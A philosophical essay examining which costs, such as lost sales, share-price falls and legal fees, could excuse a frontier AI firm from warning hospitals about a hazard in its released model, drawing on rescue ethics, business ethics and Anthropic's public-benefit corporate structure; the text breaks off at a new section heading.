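# Which costs excuse an AI firm from warning of a hazard

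## Easy rescue and the condition that it must not cost too much

A duty of easy rescue is a moral duty to prevent grave harm to other people when the rescuer can do so at small cost. Almost everyone accepts some version of it. David Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* notes that philosophers often start from this duty when they argue about other issues, such as famine relief, refugees or the donation of body parts. It also bears on frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a firm may learn before anyone else that people can use one of its models to do serious damage, and a warning from the firm may be enough to prevent it. The warning may also reduce the firm's sales and share price, weaken its position against competitors and expose it to lawsuits. Whether warning is still an easy rescue depends on which of these costs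 count, and how much.

Every principle of rescue contains a cost condition, which sets how much the rescuer may have to lose. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) use the term "required cost" for what a rescuer is morally bound to bear. Philosophers disagree far more about the required cost than about the duty itself, and much of their debate uses the example of a child drowning in a pond.

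### The drowning child

The example comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during the refugee crisis in East Bengal. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will muddy the passer-by's clothes, but the child will otherwise die. Singer used the example to argue that people in rich countries must give heavily to famine relief, and that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help weakens the obligation. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), he describes asking students about a version in which the rescuer would also miss a class. They agreed unanimously that they would have an obligation to go in.

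A few people deny that there is an obligation to rescue the child. Miller mentions a view he finds in Judith Thomson's work, on which ignoring the child would be reprehensible but would breach no obligation, because the child has no right to the rescue. Most people think the rescue is obligatory, but we can learn little from their agreement about how much a rescuer must sacrifice. As Barry and Øverland point out, muddy clothes and a missed appointment are such small sacrifices that nearly any principle of assistance would explain the obligation, even one under which people owe one another only trivial sacrifices.

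### How much each principle asks

Singer has given three different cost conditions. In his 1972 article, he says that people must prevent something bad unless they would thereby sacrifice "anything of comparable moral importance". A few lines later he offers a weaker version, which he thinks is enough for his argument about Bengal: people must prevent something very bad unless they would sacrifice "anything morally significant". In his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, he exempts the rescuer only from a sacrifice "nearly as important" as the harm.

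T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is milder. It requires a person to prevent something very bad, or to relieve someone's dire plight, when doing so takes only a "slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Scanlon also counts what the person gave up in earlier rescues, so the demands do not grow without limit.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland defend a principle close to Scanlon's, which they call Moderate. Under this principle, anyone who can prevent something very bad from happening to another person at moderate cost ought to do it, where "moderate" is relative to what the other person stands to lose. They measure the cost in welfare, so the same limit applies to money and body parts. They do not think the limit can be given an exact figure, and they rely a good deal on the ordinary meaning of "moderate".

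The differences show up when a single rescue requires a larger sacrifice. Suppose that a child will die unless the only person who can help does so, and that this person is a stranger who did nothing to cause the danger and has no special tie to the child. Must the stranger make the sacrifice?

| Price of saving the child | Nothing of comparable importance (Singer's first wording) | Nothing morally significant (Singer's second) | Nothing nearly as important (Singer's third) | Slight or even moderate sacrifice (Scanlon) | Moderate cost (Barry and Øverland) |
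|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finger | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Most of a retirement fund | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| A leg | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| The stranger's own life | No | No | No | No | No |

The answers under Singer's wordings follow Barry and Øverland's reading. Scanlon's principle gives the same answers as Moderate if "moderate" means the same in both. The answers about the leg may look surprising. To judge whether one loss is nearly as important as another, Barry and Øverland imagine an outsider who can prevent only one of the two. An outsider who could either save one person's life or save several other people from each losing a hand ought to save the life. A hand is therefore not nearly as important as a life, and presumably neither is a leg, so the stranger has no excuse under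 Singer's 2009 wording.

To illustrate the loss of a retirement fund, Barry and Øverland describe Bob, who is banking online when he overhears his neighbours talking about their dying son. With one click he could pay for the helicopter and operation the son needs, but this would take most of his savings. Barry and Øverland think Bob does nothing wrong if he does not click. In Singer's case, Bob can save a child only by letting a train destroy the vintage Bugatti in which he has invested most of his savings, and nearly everyone says he must. Barry and Øverland agree, but partly because Bob took an undue risk by keeping his savings in a car. The evidence on both sides is fairly weak, since it consists of the philosophers' own reactions and their impressions of how other people react.

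Compensation also affects how much a rescuer can be asked to give up. In another of their cases, Bob can turn an avalanche away from a child only by sending it into his new house, where he has invested most of his savings. Barry and Øverland think this is too much to ask if Bob must bear the loss alone. It may not be too much if the rest of society will repay him, and people who would refuse to share the cost have little standing to blame him for saving the house.

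*The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* (Bauhn 2011) sets the limit by the kind of loss the rescuer would suffer. Per Bauhn argues that nobody has to accept a total and permanent loss of a basic capacity, such as sight or the use of a limb, to save a stranger, but that rescuers must accept limited and temporary losses. An opera singer who would catch a cold in the water and miss some performances must still go in. This limit is more definite than "moderate", though Bauhn admits that "temporary" is vague and leaves unclear cases to the rescuer's discretion. Unlike losing a limb, giving up a large sum of money can leave a person's basic capacities intact, and Bauhn accepts that someone whose money is truly necessary to save a life must give it. Because a company's losses are nearly all financial, the choice between Bauhn's limit and Moderate could matter a great deal.

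Miller declines to set an upper limit on the cost to the rescuer. He says only that it must be significantly less than the harm to the victim, and that it is difficult to be more precise. That seems a fair account of the subject, since the principles give the same result for muddy clothes and for the stranger's life but differ on much of what lies between.

### Why there should be a limit at all

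A demandingness complaint is the claim that a supposed duty is not binding because it is too burdensome to perform. People usually raise it against consequentialism, the family of views on which the right act is always the one with the best overall results. Thomas Hurka's 2024 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, explains that such a view would require a well-off person to keep giving as long as each gift helped others more than it hurt the giver, perhaps until the giver was no better off than the recipients. Even spending an evening watching television would be wrong if the viewer could do more good at a food bank.

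For Hurka, only costs to the person who has the duty can support the complaint that morality demands too much. If morality permits a person not to die for two strangers, the strangers die, but he does not count their deaths as morality demanding too much of them. David Sobel has objected that this way of counting already assumes a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. Hurka replies that the duty applies to one person, so only effects on that person bear on how demanding it is. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, is less comfortable with the asymmetry. He observes that talk of "sacrifice" directs attention to people who are well enough off to make one. He thinks philosophers must also ask whether those who would go without help have sufficient reason to accept their fate.

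Samuel Scheffler gave the complaint its best-known theoretical form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He proposed what he called an agent-centred prerogative, or personal prerogative: a permission for each person to give their own life and projects more weight than an impartial view would. The arithmetic is simple. Let *c* be what the rescuer would lose, *b* what others would gain, and *M* the extra weight that the rescuer may give to their own losses. The rescuer may decline as long as

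*M* × *c* ≥ *b*.

If *M* is ten, someone who would lose one unit of welfare may decline to produce a benefit of ten units for others, but not a benefit of eleven. The prerogative permits people to refuse a sacrifice but does not require them to.

*M* has no settled value, and a single value may not fit every case. Hurka describes a refinement in which *M* grows with the size of the loss. A person might have to accept a headache if the benefit to others was five times as great, but not the loss of both legs unless the benefit was twenty or thirty times as great. Some losses, such as death by torture, may never be required. Shelly Kagan pointed out that, taken alone, the prerogative would also allow people to inflict harm for their own benefit, so any view that includes it needs a separate prohibition on doing harm.

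Philosophers devised these limits for individual human beings, as their reasons show. Scheffler starts from the fact that people's concerns and commitments arise from their own point of view, and are not proportioned to how much those things matter from an impersonal one. Bernard Williams had earlier objected that consequentialism treats the projects that give someone an identity as no more important to that person than anyone else's. Fiona Woollard argues that people's bodies, time and resources would not really belong to them if they had to give them up whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. Others appeal to people's freedom to choose how to live their own lives.

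Scanlon's current argument is based on security. Everyone has strong reason to want parts of their life to be off limits to other people's demands. He discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which Grey could give an organ to White, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. If organs always had to go to whoever would benefit most, White could not count on keeping the organ either, since someone who would benefit even more might come along. Each person is both a possible giver and a possible receiver, and Scanlon thinks that, on reflection, they have insufficient reason to reject a rule that lets people keep their organs. In the pond case, however, a general duty to wade in doesn't undermine the benefit of being rescued, and the rescuer loses little, so the reasons for wanting the duty are much stronger than the reasons against it.

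All of these arguments depend on the rescuer having a life to lead, and whether a company has any claim to the same protection is a separate dispute. Barry and Øverland also offer a more practical reason for a limit, which might apply more readily to companies. They suggest that if rescuers had to bear more than moderate costs, people would avoid accidents and people in need so as not to incur the duty, and more harm would go unprevented. Similarly, a firm that faced ruinous duties to warn about every hazard it found might look for fewer hazards. This reason holds only to the extent that firms would respond to incentives in this way.

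### What the rescuer loses on balance

A cost condition needs a way of measuring costs as well as a limit on them. In *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, Stephanie Collins develops a way to measure costs for what she calls the assistance principle. This is roughly the principle that anyone who can fulfil someone's important interests at not too high a cost has a duty to do so. Collins uses "agent" for whoever has the duty, whether an individual or a collective, so her method does not require the rescuer to be a person.

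She treats the rescuer's sacrifice as an opportunity cost, meaning what the rescuer forgoes by acting. Her baseline for measuring a loss is what would have happened if the rescuer had not acted, not how things stood the day before. If the rain was about to ruin the passer-by's shoes anyway, ruining them in the pond does not count as a loss.

The sacrifice is also net. Suppose that a rescuer ruins a pair of shoes but comes away with a warm glow of self-satisfaction. The shoes are a gross cost and the glow is a gross benefit, and Collins sets one against the other to find what the rescuer has lost on balance. A second version replaces the glow with money. If the child's parents give the rescuer a gift that covers the shoes, the loss of the shoes is real, but it can no longer make the rescue too costly. So the net sacrifice is

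what the rescuer loses by acting − what the rescuer gains by acting,

with both terms relative to not acting. Because people have to decide beforehand, Collins weights each possible gain and loss by how likely it is. She also measures them by a standard that others can share, since people will use the result to settle what they owe one another, and the rescuer's own valuation cannot decide that.

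Vanessa Carbonell has argued for counting gross losses instead, because a gain in one part of life does not always make up for a loss in another. New political freedoms, for example, do not restore lost health. Collins replies that some gains and losses clearly can offset each other, as with the gift and the shoes. Where they cannot, she adds, the loss does not erase the gain any more than the gain repairs the loss. She concedes that a few losses, perhaps of basic civil rights or of close family, may be so grave that no benefit could make the overall result acceptable. This dispute matters less for a company than for a person, because lost sales and legal fees are sums of money that a gain in money can offset directly.

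Collins adds that costs to the person being rescued count too. A clumsy swimmer who would save a child but leave the child with concussion has to take the concussion into account. Collins also notes that small costs add up. If saving one life takes a day, saving 20,000 lives takes almost 55 years, and Collins thinks that a person may cite the total in refusing to go on, but not in refusing to start. Someone who could rescue ten children out of a hundred before the cost became excessive must still rescue ten.

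Collins's test is whether the expected benefits to rescuer and recipient together, suitably weighted, are at least as great as their combined expected costs, but she gives no figure for "too high". With equal weights, her test would be close to Singer's first wording, since losing a leg to save a life is a net gain for the two people together. Her account is therefore most useful for deciding which costs and benefits to count, and the principles of Singer, Scanlon, and Barry and Øverland are still needed to decide how much cost is too much.

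### A firm with a warning to give

A hypothetical frontier AI firm has a market value of $800 billion and revenue of $40 billion a year. It learns that outsiders can shut down hospital networks using a model it has already released. Nobody else has noticed. If the firm gives a warning, the hospitals can protect themselves. The firm's managers expect the warning to have the following costs.

| Expected loss | Amount | In proportion |
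|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $2 billion | 5% of yearly revenue |
| of which customers take to rivals | $1.5 billion | three quarters of the lost sales |
| Fall in the share price | $16 billion | 2% of market value |
| Legal costs | $0.5 billion | 1.25% of yearly revenue |

Adding these up to get a total cost of $18.5 billion would probably count some losses twice. A share price reflects what investors expect the firm to earn, so part of the $16 billion is likely their estimate of the lost sales and legal costs. The lost sales also overstate the lost profit, because a firm that serves fewer customers spends less on serving them.

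The figures are also gross, since they leave out what the firm would lose by keeping quiet. Suppose that silence carried a one in ten chance of an attack that the public traced to the model, and that such an attack would cost the firm $10 billion in lost business and claims. The expected cost of silence would be $1 billion, which would reduce the net sacrifice from lost sales and legal costs from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. A higher chance of discovery could make the warning profitable. On Collins's account, the hospitals' costs also belong in the calculation, since hospitals may have to take systems offline to repair them.

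The firm's case differs from the pond case in two ways. The first is that the firm is far from the hospitals. Distance makes no difference for Singer, but Miller grounds the duty of rescue in a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, so someone who shares his view would have to base a duty to warn on something else. The second and more important difference is that the firm released the model. Barry and Øverland stipulate that their rescuer did nothing to put the child in danger, and they regard it as fairly uncontroversial that someone who had would owe much more. Bauhn likewise gives a special duty to the person who pushed the child in. Easy rescue therefore sets a minimum for the firm, which would have to bear any loss that a mere bystander would have to bear, and might have to bear losses that would excuse a bystander.

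A manager who says "we cannot warn them, it would cost us billions" is treating three separate questions as one. Each loss in the table raises all three.

Whether a loss counts as a cost of warning depends on the baseline. Sales that the firm was about to lose anyway don't count, and neither does a loss that the warning offsets in some other way. Some of the $2 billion may also come from customers who would not have bought the product had they known about the hazard, and it is debatable whether losing their money should morally count as a cost.

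Who bears a cost affects what kind of objection it can support. Shareholders bear the fall in the share price, employees may bear some of the lost revenue, and the firm loses $1.5 billion to its rivals. Only a cost to the one who has the duty can support the complaint that the duty is too demanding. An objection based on costs to third parties would need a different argument, and the principles differ on whether such costs count. Singer's first wording includes them, because it exempts a rescuer whose act would cause something comparably bad to happen. Collins's cost condition includes only costs to the agent and the recipient.

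Legal costs of $0.5 billion would ruin almost any individual, but they are about 0.06 per cent of this firm's market value. It is debatable whether the absolute amount or the proportion matters more in deciding if the cost excuses the firm. On Moderate, neither settles the question, because whether a cost is moderate depends on how it compares with what the victims stand to lose, and here the victims are patients in hospitals whose networks have gone down.

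## The view that a firm's losses count because shareholders bear them

The managers of the invented firm would lose little of their own money by warning the hospitals. Most of the loss would fall on the shareholders, who include ordinary people saving for retirement through pension funds. On one view, a company's losses can limit its duty to warn because shareholders, unlike the company, have lives of their own to lead. The managers are looking after the shareholders' money, so the shareholders bear any sacrifice the firm makes.

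This view needs careful wording. If the duty to warn belongs to the firm and the loss falls on shareholders, their loss is a third-party cost, which on Hurka's account cannot support a demandingness complaint. The argument is stronger if the duty belongs to the shareholders themselves:

1. A person may refuse to make a large sacrifice to rescue strangers.
2. Shareholders are persons, and what the firm loses, they lose.
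3. Managers act for the shareholders, so they may refuse on the shareholders' behalf any sacrifice that the shareholders could refuse for themselves.
4. If a warning would cost the shareholders more than they must bear, the managers may keep quiet.

The argument doesn't establish how much each shareholder loses, which may be very little. Writers on business ethics have examined its third step most closely.

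### Friedman on spending other people's money

Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970) is the best-known defence of the idea that managers work for shareholders. Friedman, an economist, argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and has to run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. He says an executive who pursues a social goal at the expense of profit is spending "someone else's money". The money is the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages fall. Friedman compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which he thinks only elected governments should do.

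Friedman objects only to doing good at other people's expense. He does not deny that people have duties to strangers. In his view, executives can give away their own income or resign on grounds of conscience, and the sole owner of a business can spend its profits on good causes because the money is the owner's.

Friedman's examples are holding down prices to fight inflation, hiring the long-term unemployed in place of better-qualified workers, and reducing pollution by more than the law requires or the firm's interests justify. Pollution is the closest to a dangerous AI model, since in both cases the harm comes from the firm's own activities. But two of his arguments are much weaker when the social goal is to warn people. He argues that executives lack the expertise to pursue social goals, since someone who can run a company need not know how to reduce inflation. A frontier AI firm, however,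 probably understands its own model better than anyone else does. He also argues that shareholders could spend their own money on the cause if they wanted to, but shareholders who have never heard of the hazard cannot warn anybody about it.

Friedman also says that managers pursuing profit must keep to the basic rules of society, including both law and "ethical custom". At the end of the article he quotes his book *Capitalism and Freedom*, which restricts business to "open and free competition without deception or fraud". His view would therefore not excuse a firm that assured hospitals its model was safe while knowing that it was not.

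Silence is a harder case, because whether it deceives anyone depends on what the firm has said before and what its customers would naturally take silence to mean. An appeal to ethical custom could go further, since nearly everyone accepts a duty of easy rescue, and a firm that refused an easy rescue would seem to break with custom even if it had told no lies. But Friedman never explains what ethical custom includes, and he can't have meant it to include every social responsibility that he attacks. One can derive a duty to warn from his article, but only with some interpretation.

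Friedman does not object to profitable good deeds. A large employer in a small town, for example, may improve the town's amenities to make recruiting easier. The same reasoning would favour a warning whenever silence would cost more. For the invented firm, a warning costs $2.5 billion and an attack that the public traces to the model costs $10 billion, so by Friedman's principle the managers should warn if the chance of such an attack is more than 25 per cent.

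### What moral shareholders would want

In *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?* (Mejia 2021), the business ethicist Santiago Mejia accepts for the sake of argument that managers act for shareholders, and argues that this role requires them to carry out some rescues.

Mejia starts from an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another person acts himself. If it would be wrong for me to do something, it is also wrong for me to have my agent do it. He concludes that managers should ask what *moral* shareholders, who care about their returns but keep within morality, would want, rather than what the actual shareholders want. One objection is that the law forbids managers to favour one group of shareholders over another. Mejia replies that moral shareholders are not an interest group, and that a law forbidding managers to side with them would encourage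 immoral behaviour and need reform.

But managers do not inherit all of the shareholders' duties. Mejia distinguishes two kinds of freedom that a duty can leave. *Discretion* is the freedom to decline to help on a particular occasion because you would rather do something else. *Latitude* is the freedom to choose how, when and whom to help. Suppose a traveller abroad asks for directions and you are the only passer-by who speaks his language. You have discretion, since you may sometimes decline such requests, though it would be callous never to help. But you have hardly any latitude, because the only way to help is to give this traveller directions now.

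Combining the two gives Mejia's account of what managers must do.

| Shareholders' duty | Discretion | Latitude | Must managers perform it for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | Yes | Yes | No, unless shareholders have agreed to it |
| Costlier or less urgent rescues; favours to loyal employees and suppliers | Yes | Little | Yes, but not on every occasion |
| Strict duties of rescue | No | Little | Yes |

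Decisions about charity belong to the shareholders because they can give on their own, and because they differ in what they care about and how much they can afford. A manager who gives on their behalf takes that choice away from them. Rescues are different because the company may be the only one able to help.

Mejia finds four features of the drowning child case that together explain why the passer-by has no discretion:

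- The victim faces grave consequences.
- The sacrifice is minor.
- The rescuer is able to help.
- The rescuer is uniquely well placed to do so.

Mejia adds that these may not be sufficient in every case. To show that companies can face strict duties too, he adapts an example from Thomas Donaldson. An earthquake devastates a country, and thousands of people need blood transfusions. A highly profitable multinational has a branch there, with access to medical workers who know the difficult terrain, and no other organisation can get the blood to the victims. The operation would be fairly cheap and carry little risk. A shareholder could donate blood but could not deliver it in time. Mejia concludes that moral shareholders would want the manager to act, and that the manager must do so.

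If he is right, the argument from shareholders' losses partly supports warning, because managers may refuse on shareholders' behalf only what shareholders could refuse themselves, and nobody may refuse an easy rescue.

### Whether the warning would be a strict duty

The invented firm clearly meets three of Mejia's conditions. An attack on hospital networks could kill patients. The firm can prevent much of the harm by telling the hospitals, and it is uniquely well placed to do so because nobody else has noticed the hazard. Whether it must warn them therefore depends on whether the sacrifice is minor.

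Mejia says that a strict duty may become discretionary if the rescue requires large investments or long commitments, or if it brings "significant legal or reputational risks". An AI firm that announces a danger in its own product nearly always risks lawsuits and bad publicity. If any serious prospect of either made the duty discretionary, hardly any such warning would be strictly required. The earthquake case does not test this exception, since a company that hands out blood after an earthquake can expect gratitude.

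Mejia does not say how large a risk has to be to count as significant. A $0.5 billion legal bill and $2 billion in lost sales both sound significant. But he calls the sacrifice in the earthquake case minor partly because the company is highly profitable, which suggests that he would compare the loss with the firm's means. On that reading, a 2 per cent fall in the value of the shares is probably minor, while a 40 per cent fall would not be.

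Suppose, though, that the risks are significant and the duty becomes discretionary. The managers would still have to take it seriously, and Mejia says that a grave enough need may override the company's financial strategy. He suggests three ways for managers to decide when to help:

- They can ask shareholders to approve general policies in advance. But shareholders seldom take part in such decisions, and the policies may be too vague to settle particular cases. Consulting shareholders about a specific secret hazard would reveal it.
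- They can imagine what shareholders would want. People who do this tend to imagine others as being like themselves.
- They can favour rescues that suit the firm's financial strategy, since nearly all shareholders want a return. This would count against most warnings about the firm's own products, whatever the need.

Discretion also seems a poor fit here. It makes sense for someone who gives to one charity this year and another the next, because their overall record can still be generous. A firm that doesn't warn the hospitals can't make it up to the patients by warning someone else about a different hazard.

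Mejia's discussion of the drug company Merck suggests a better way to divide the duty. Merck developed Mectizan, a treatment for river blindness, which threatened 85 million people. Most of them could not pay, and Merck decided to give the drug away for as long as anyone needed it. Mejia argues that if strict duties require a uniquely well-placed rescuer, Merck had discretion over whether to make and distribute the drug itself, because other companies could have made it. But only Merck could give them permission, so it had a strict duty at least to give up its patent rights or allow others to produce the drug, which would have cost it very little.

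An AI firm's duties might divide in the same way. Security companies can repair the hospitals' networks, so the firm may be free to decide whether to send its own engineers or pay for the work. But only the firm can tell the hospitals what it has found. The comparison is imperfect, because releasing a patent on a drug for people who could not pay would have cost Merck almost nothing, while the warning could cost the AI firm billions.

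Another reason not to rely too heavily on the exception for legal and reputational risks is that Mejia is writing about beneficence, the duty to help people one has not wronged. He treats a company's duty to repair damage it has caused and profited from as a matter of justice. The invented firm released the model that threatens the hospitals, so it may have a duty of justice, which is not necessarily weakened by the risks that weaken a duty of beneficence.

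### Dunfee's minimum

Another approach is to give the firm's obligation a figure. Thomas Dunfee tried this in 2006, when he asked what drug companies owed to people with AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. De los Reyes (2022), in *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, sets out Dunfee's formula and examines it at length. It applies to a firm that is at least as able as any other to rescue the victims of a human catastrophe. Such a firm must devote substantial resources to helping them, and the least it may spend is the largest of four amounts. Applied to the invented AI firm, with figures made up for the purpose, they might be:

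| Yearly spending on social initiatives | Amount |
|---|---|
| The firm, most recent year | $120 million |
| The firm, average over five years | $80 million |
| Average for firms in its industry | $100 million |
| Average for firms in its home country | $30 million |

The firm would owe at least $120 million. If it had spent only $60 million in the most recent year, it would owe $100 million, because the industry average would then be the largest figure. The money may come from the existing budget for social initiatives, and the firm may keep supporting other equally compelling causes.

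Dunfee makes an exception where "financial exigency justifies a lower level of investment". His example is again Merck, which faced large liabilities over its painkiller Vioxx and might not have been able to keep up its contributions. He does not say how far the minimum then falls. A 2 per cent fall in the share price of an $800 billion company would not normally be a financial exigency, so the invented firm could not use the exception.

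It is unclear what counts as the firm's contribution when the formula is applied to a warning. If the $2.5 billion in lost sales and legal costs counts, the contribution is about twenty times the minimum. If only the money that the firm devotes to the rescue counts, the contribution might be $5 million in staff time, which is well within the minimum. The second reading seems to be the intended one, since the formula compares the contribution with a budget for social initiatives. On either reading, the formula sets only a minimum, so a firm cannot escape a duty merely by showing that the duty would cost more than the minimum. The formula also applies only once a catastrophe is under way and hundreds of thousands of people are suffering severe injury, deprivation or death, whereas warnings are most useful before then.

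Wim Dubbink objects that Dunfee has turned rescue into a sort of voluntary tax. As de los Reyes reports the objection, a person at the pond has to ask what needs doing here and now, whereas a company could pay Dunfee's minimum without rescuing anyone. And if the obligation is only to pay, there is no reason for it to fall only on firms with a unique ability to help.

De los Reyes agrees and adds objections of his own. Dunfee never properly explains why companies have the obligation. His closest attempt is a comparison with a doctor who sees allergic children being stung by bees, but the manager of a large company is not as free to act as a doctor in the street. Dunfee also doesn't explain why a firm with no social budget should have to match the average of its industry or country. And the size of the minimum depends on what firms usually spend, not on how urgently the victims need help.

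De los Reyes keeps what he takes to be the intuition behind the formula, that a company should do what it can afford after considering everyone with a stake in it. He argues that when a company can afford to save lives and is especially well placed to do so, managers committed to other people's well-being cannot refuse without losing their integrity. He deliberately gives no method for calculating what a company can afford. He also addresses his argument to managers who already have that commitment, so it gives other managers no reason to warn.

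Some writers want to exempt businesses altogether from the duty of bystanders to respond to a bad situation they are not to blame for, because they think such a duty would ruin a business. Dubbink's *The Bystander in Commercial Life* (2016) describes and rejects this view. The fear of ruin arises mainly from problems like child labour, mass poverty and epidemics, which are too large for any firm to solve. Dubbink argues that the duty to respond to these is one of beneficence, which leaves a firm enough leeway to pursue its other concerns. The fear has even less basis when a firm knows of one flaw in one of its own models and has a limited number of people to warn.

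### Fairness to an institution's members

In *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum 2014), the bioethicists Tina Rulli and Joseph Millum propose an institutional duty of easy rescue, with a limit that does not depend on anyone's personal prerogative. When a person refuses a rescue that demands a large sacrifice, the usual justification is self-interest, and how much weight that should have is controversial. An institution has a different justification, because it has obligations to all of its members, and spending without limit on one rescue would be unfair to the others who have claims on its resources. Beyond some threshold, which Rulli and Millum do not try to specify, it should provide smaller benefits to more people instead.

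The idea that an institution's losses count because its members bear them is meant mainly for government institutions, such as public health systems. It could be extended to companies by treating shareholders as the members. Managers could then argue that an expensive warning would be unfair to the shareholders, whose money would pay for it.

But the analogy is weak in an important respect. Rulli and Millum give priority to people according to need, and the members they have in mind include other patients who will go without treatment. Shareholders who receive a slightly lower return usually have no comparable need. The limit would have more force if the warning threatened the firm's ability to meet urgent obligations, such as paying pensions it had promised to former staff.

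Another part of Rulli and Millum's account supports larger rescues by institutions. An institution can spread the burden so that nobody suffers a large uncompensated loss, as when taxpayers fund a fire brigade. A company with many shareholders can spread its losses too. But Rulli and Millum also think that an institution is responsible first for its own population, which for a health system is the people it serves. Most of the patients in the threatened hospitals have no such relationship with the AI firm. The firm's release of the model is a better basis for holding it responsible for them.

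### Losing money and owing loyalty

People who defend a firm's silence often conflate the claim that lost returns are a cost with the claim that managers owe investors a duty that competes with the duty to warn, though either can be true without the other.

Lost returns can be a cost even when there is no competing duty, as with Friedman's sole owner. If she warns the public and her business suffers, she bears the loss but hasn't betrayed any investors. By contrast, a manager's only shareholder might be so rich that losing the whole investment would make no difference to her life. Her loss would hardly support a complaint that the rescue demands too much of her. Yet the manager might still owe her loyalty, and it would be wrong for him to give her money to a museum.

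The two claims also need different evidence. To support the claim about cost, managers would have to show that the net sacrifice is more than shareholders must bear, so a small loss would not be enough. To support the claim about a competing duty, they would have to show that they have promised, or are legally obliged, to put returns ahead of the warning. If they have such a promise or obligation, even a small loss might matter, because a promise does not lapse just because little money is at stake.

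The competing duty is usually called fiduciary duty, the duty of directors and managers to act loyally and carefully for those whose interests they manage. De los Reyes reports that Norman Bowie thinks the duty to seek profit for shareholders overrides any duty of beneficence. Mejia gives a good reason to doubt this for easy rescues. Shareholders have no right to refuse an easy rescue themselves, so they cannot give their managers a duty to refuse it for them. Bowie's view may have more force where the duty to help is discretionary.

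Doctors owe their patients confidentiality, which is a duty of loyalty. Rulli and Millum point out that psychiatrists nevertheless have a moral and legal duty to warn people whom a dangerous patient threatens, and that this duty can override confidentiality. Psychiatrists have this duty even though doctors in the United States who break a confidence may risk civil or criminal liability. If a duty to warn can override loyalty to a patient, it is hard to see why it should not also override loyalty to shareholders.

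### What the law lets AI firms do

Whether the competing duty exists in law depends partly on the kind of company. Even for ordinary companies, its extent is disputed. Friedman's followers assume that managers must put shareholders' returns first, but de los Reyes cites several business and legal scholars who deny this. Joseph Bower and Lynn Paine, for example, think the idea is confused as a matter of corporate law.

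Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which, unlike ordinary companies, pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic incorporated, the board may pursue three things at once: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

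Hospitals threatened by a company's model are clearly among those its conduct materially affects, so its directors could hardly claim that their duty to investors forbids them to consider the hospitals. But the law does not specify how much weight to give each interest, so a board might consider the hospitals and still decide to say nothing.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he suggests that Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the platform. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have had to consider more than the price. A sale is an unusually strong case for putting the duty to shareholders first, because the price is all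 that departing shareholders will receive. Directors considering a warning also have to think about what an attack would do to the company's future.

Nobody yet knows how well the legal form will work when the public benefit is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporter that this would be the real test. The few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

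### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, separates ownership from control to an unusual degree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock, four of which matter here.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
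|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

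Public investors cannot overrule anybody. The trust has five trustee seats, and its power does not expire. The co-founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

This arrangement does not fit Friedman's description of managers well. He thought shareholders' selection of executives was justified only because executives serve as their agents. At Anthropic, the trust selects most of the board. Friedman also asked whether shareholders would fire an executive who sacrificed their profits. Anthropic's public shareholders lack the votes to do that, so its managers could not plausibly claim that those shareholders would replace them for giving a costly warning.

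Managers may still owe a duty to investors who have no votes, just as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance owes a duty to the child, who has no power over the trustee. These investors may even need more protection, since they have no other way to defend their interests. They also bear the loss when the share price falls, whoever controls the company.

What investors agreed to when they bought their shares matters more than their votes. Mejia thinks people who buy shares in a company with a well-advertised policy of giving to charity have tacitly agreed to that policy, and Dunfee makes a similar point about companies with social programmes. People who invest in a company with a declared public benefit have likewise been told that returns are not its only aim, so it would be odd for them to complain that the company betrayed their trust by warning about a dangerous model.

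It is less certain how much shareholders have agreed to lose. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, investors might reasonably expect the company to accept modest losses for its mission, such as a 2 per cent fall in the share price, but not ruinous ones.

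## The view that a firm has no claim to the limits that protect persons

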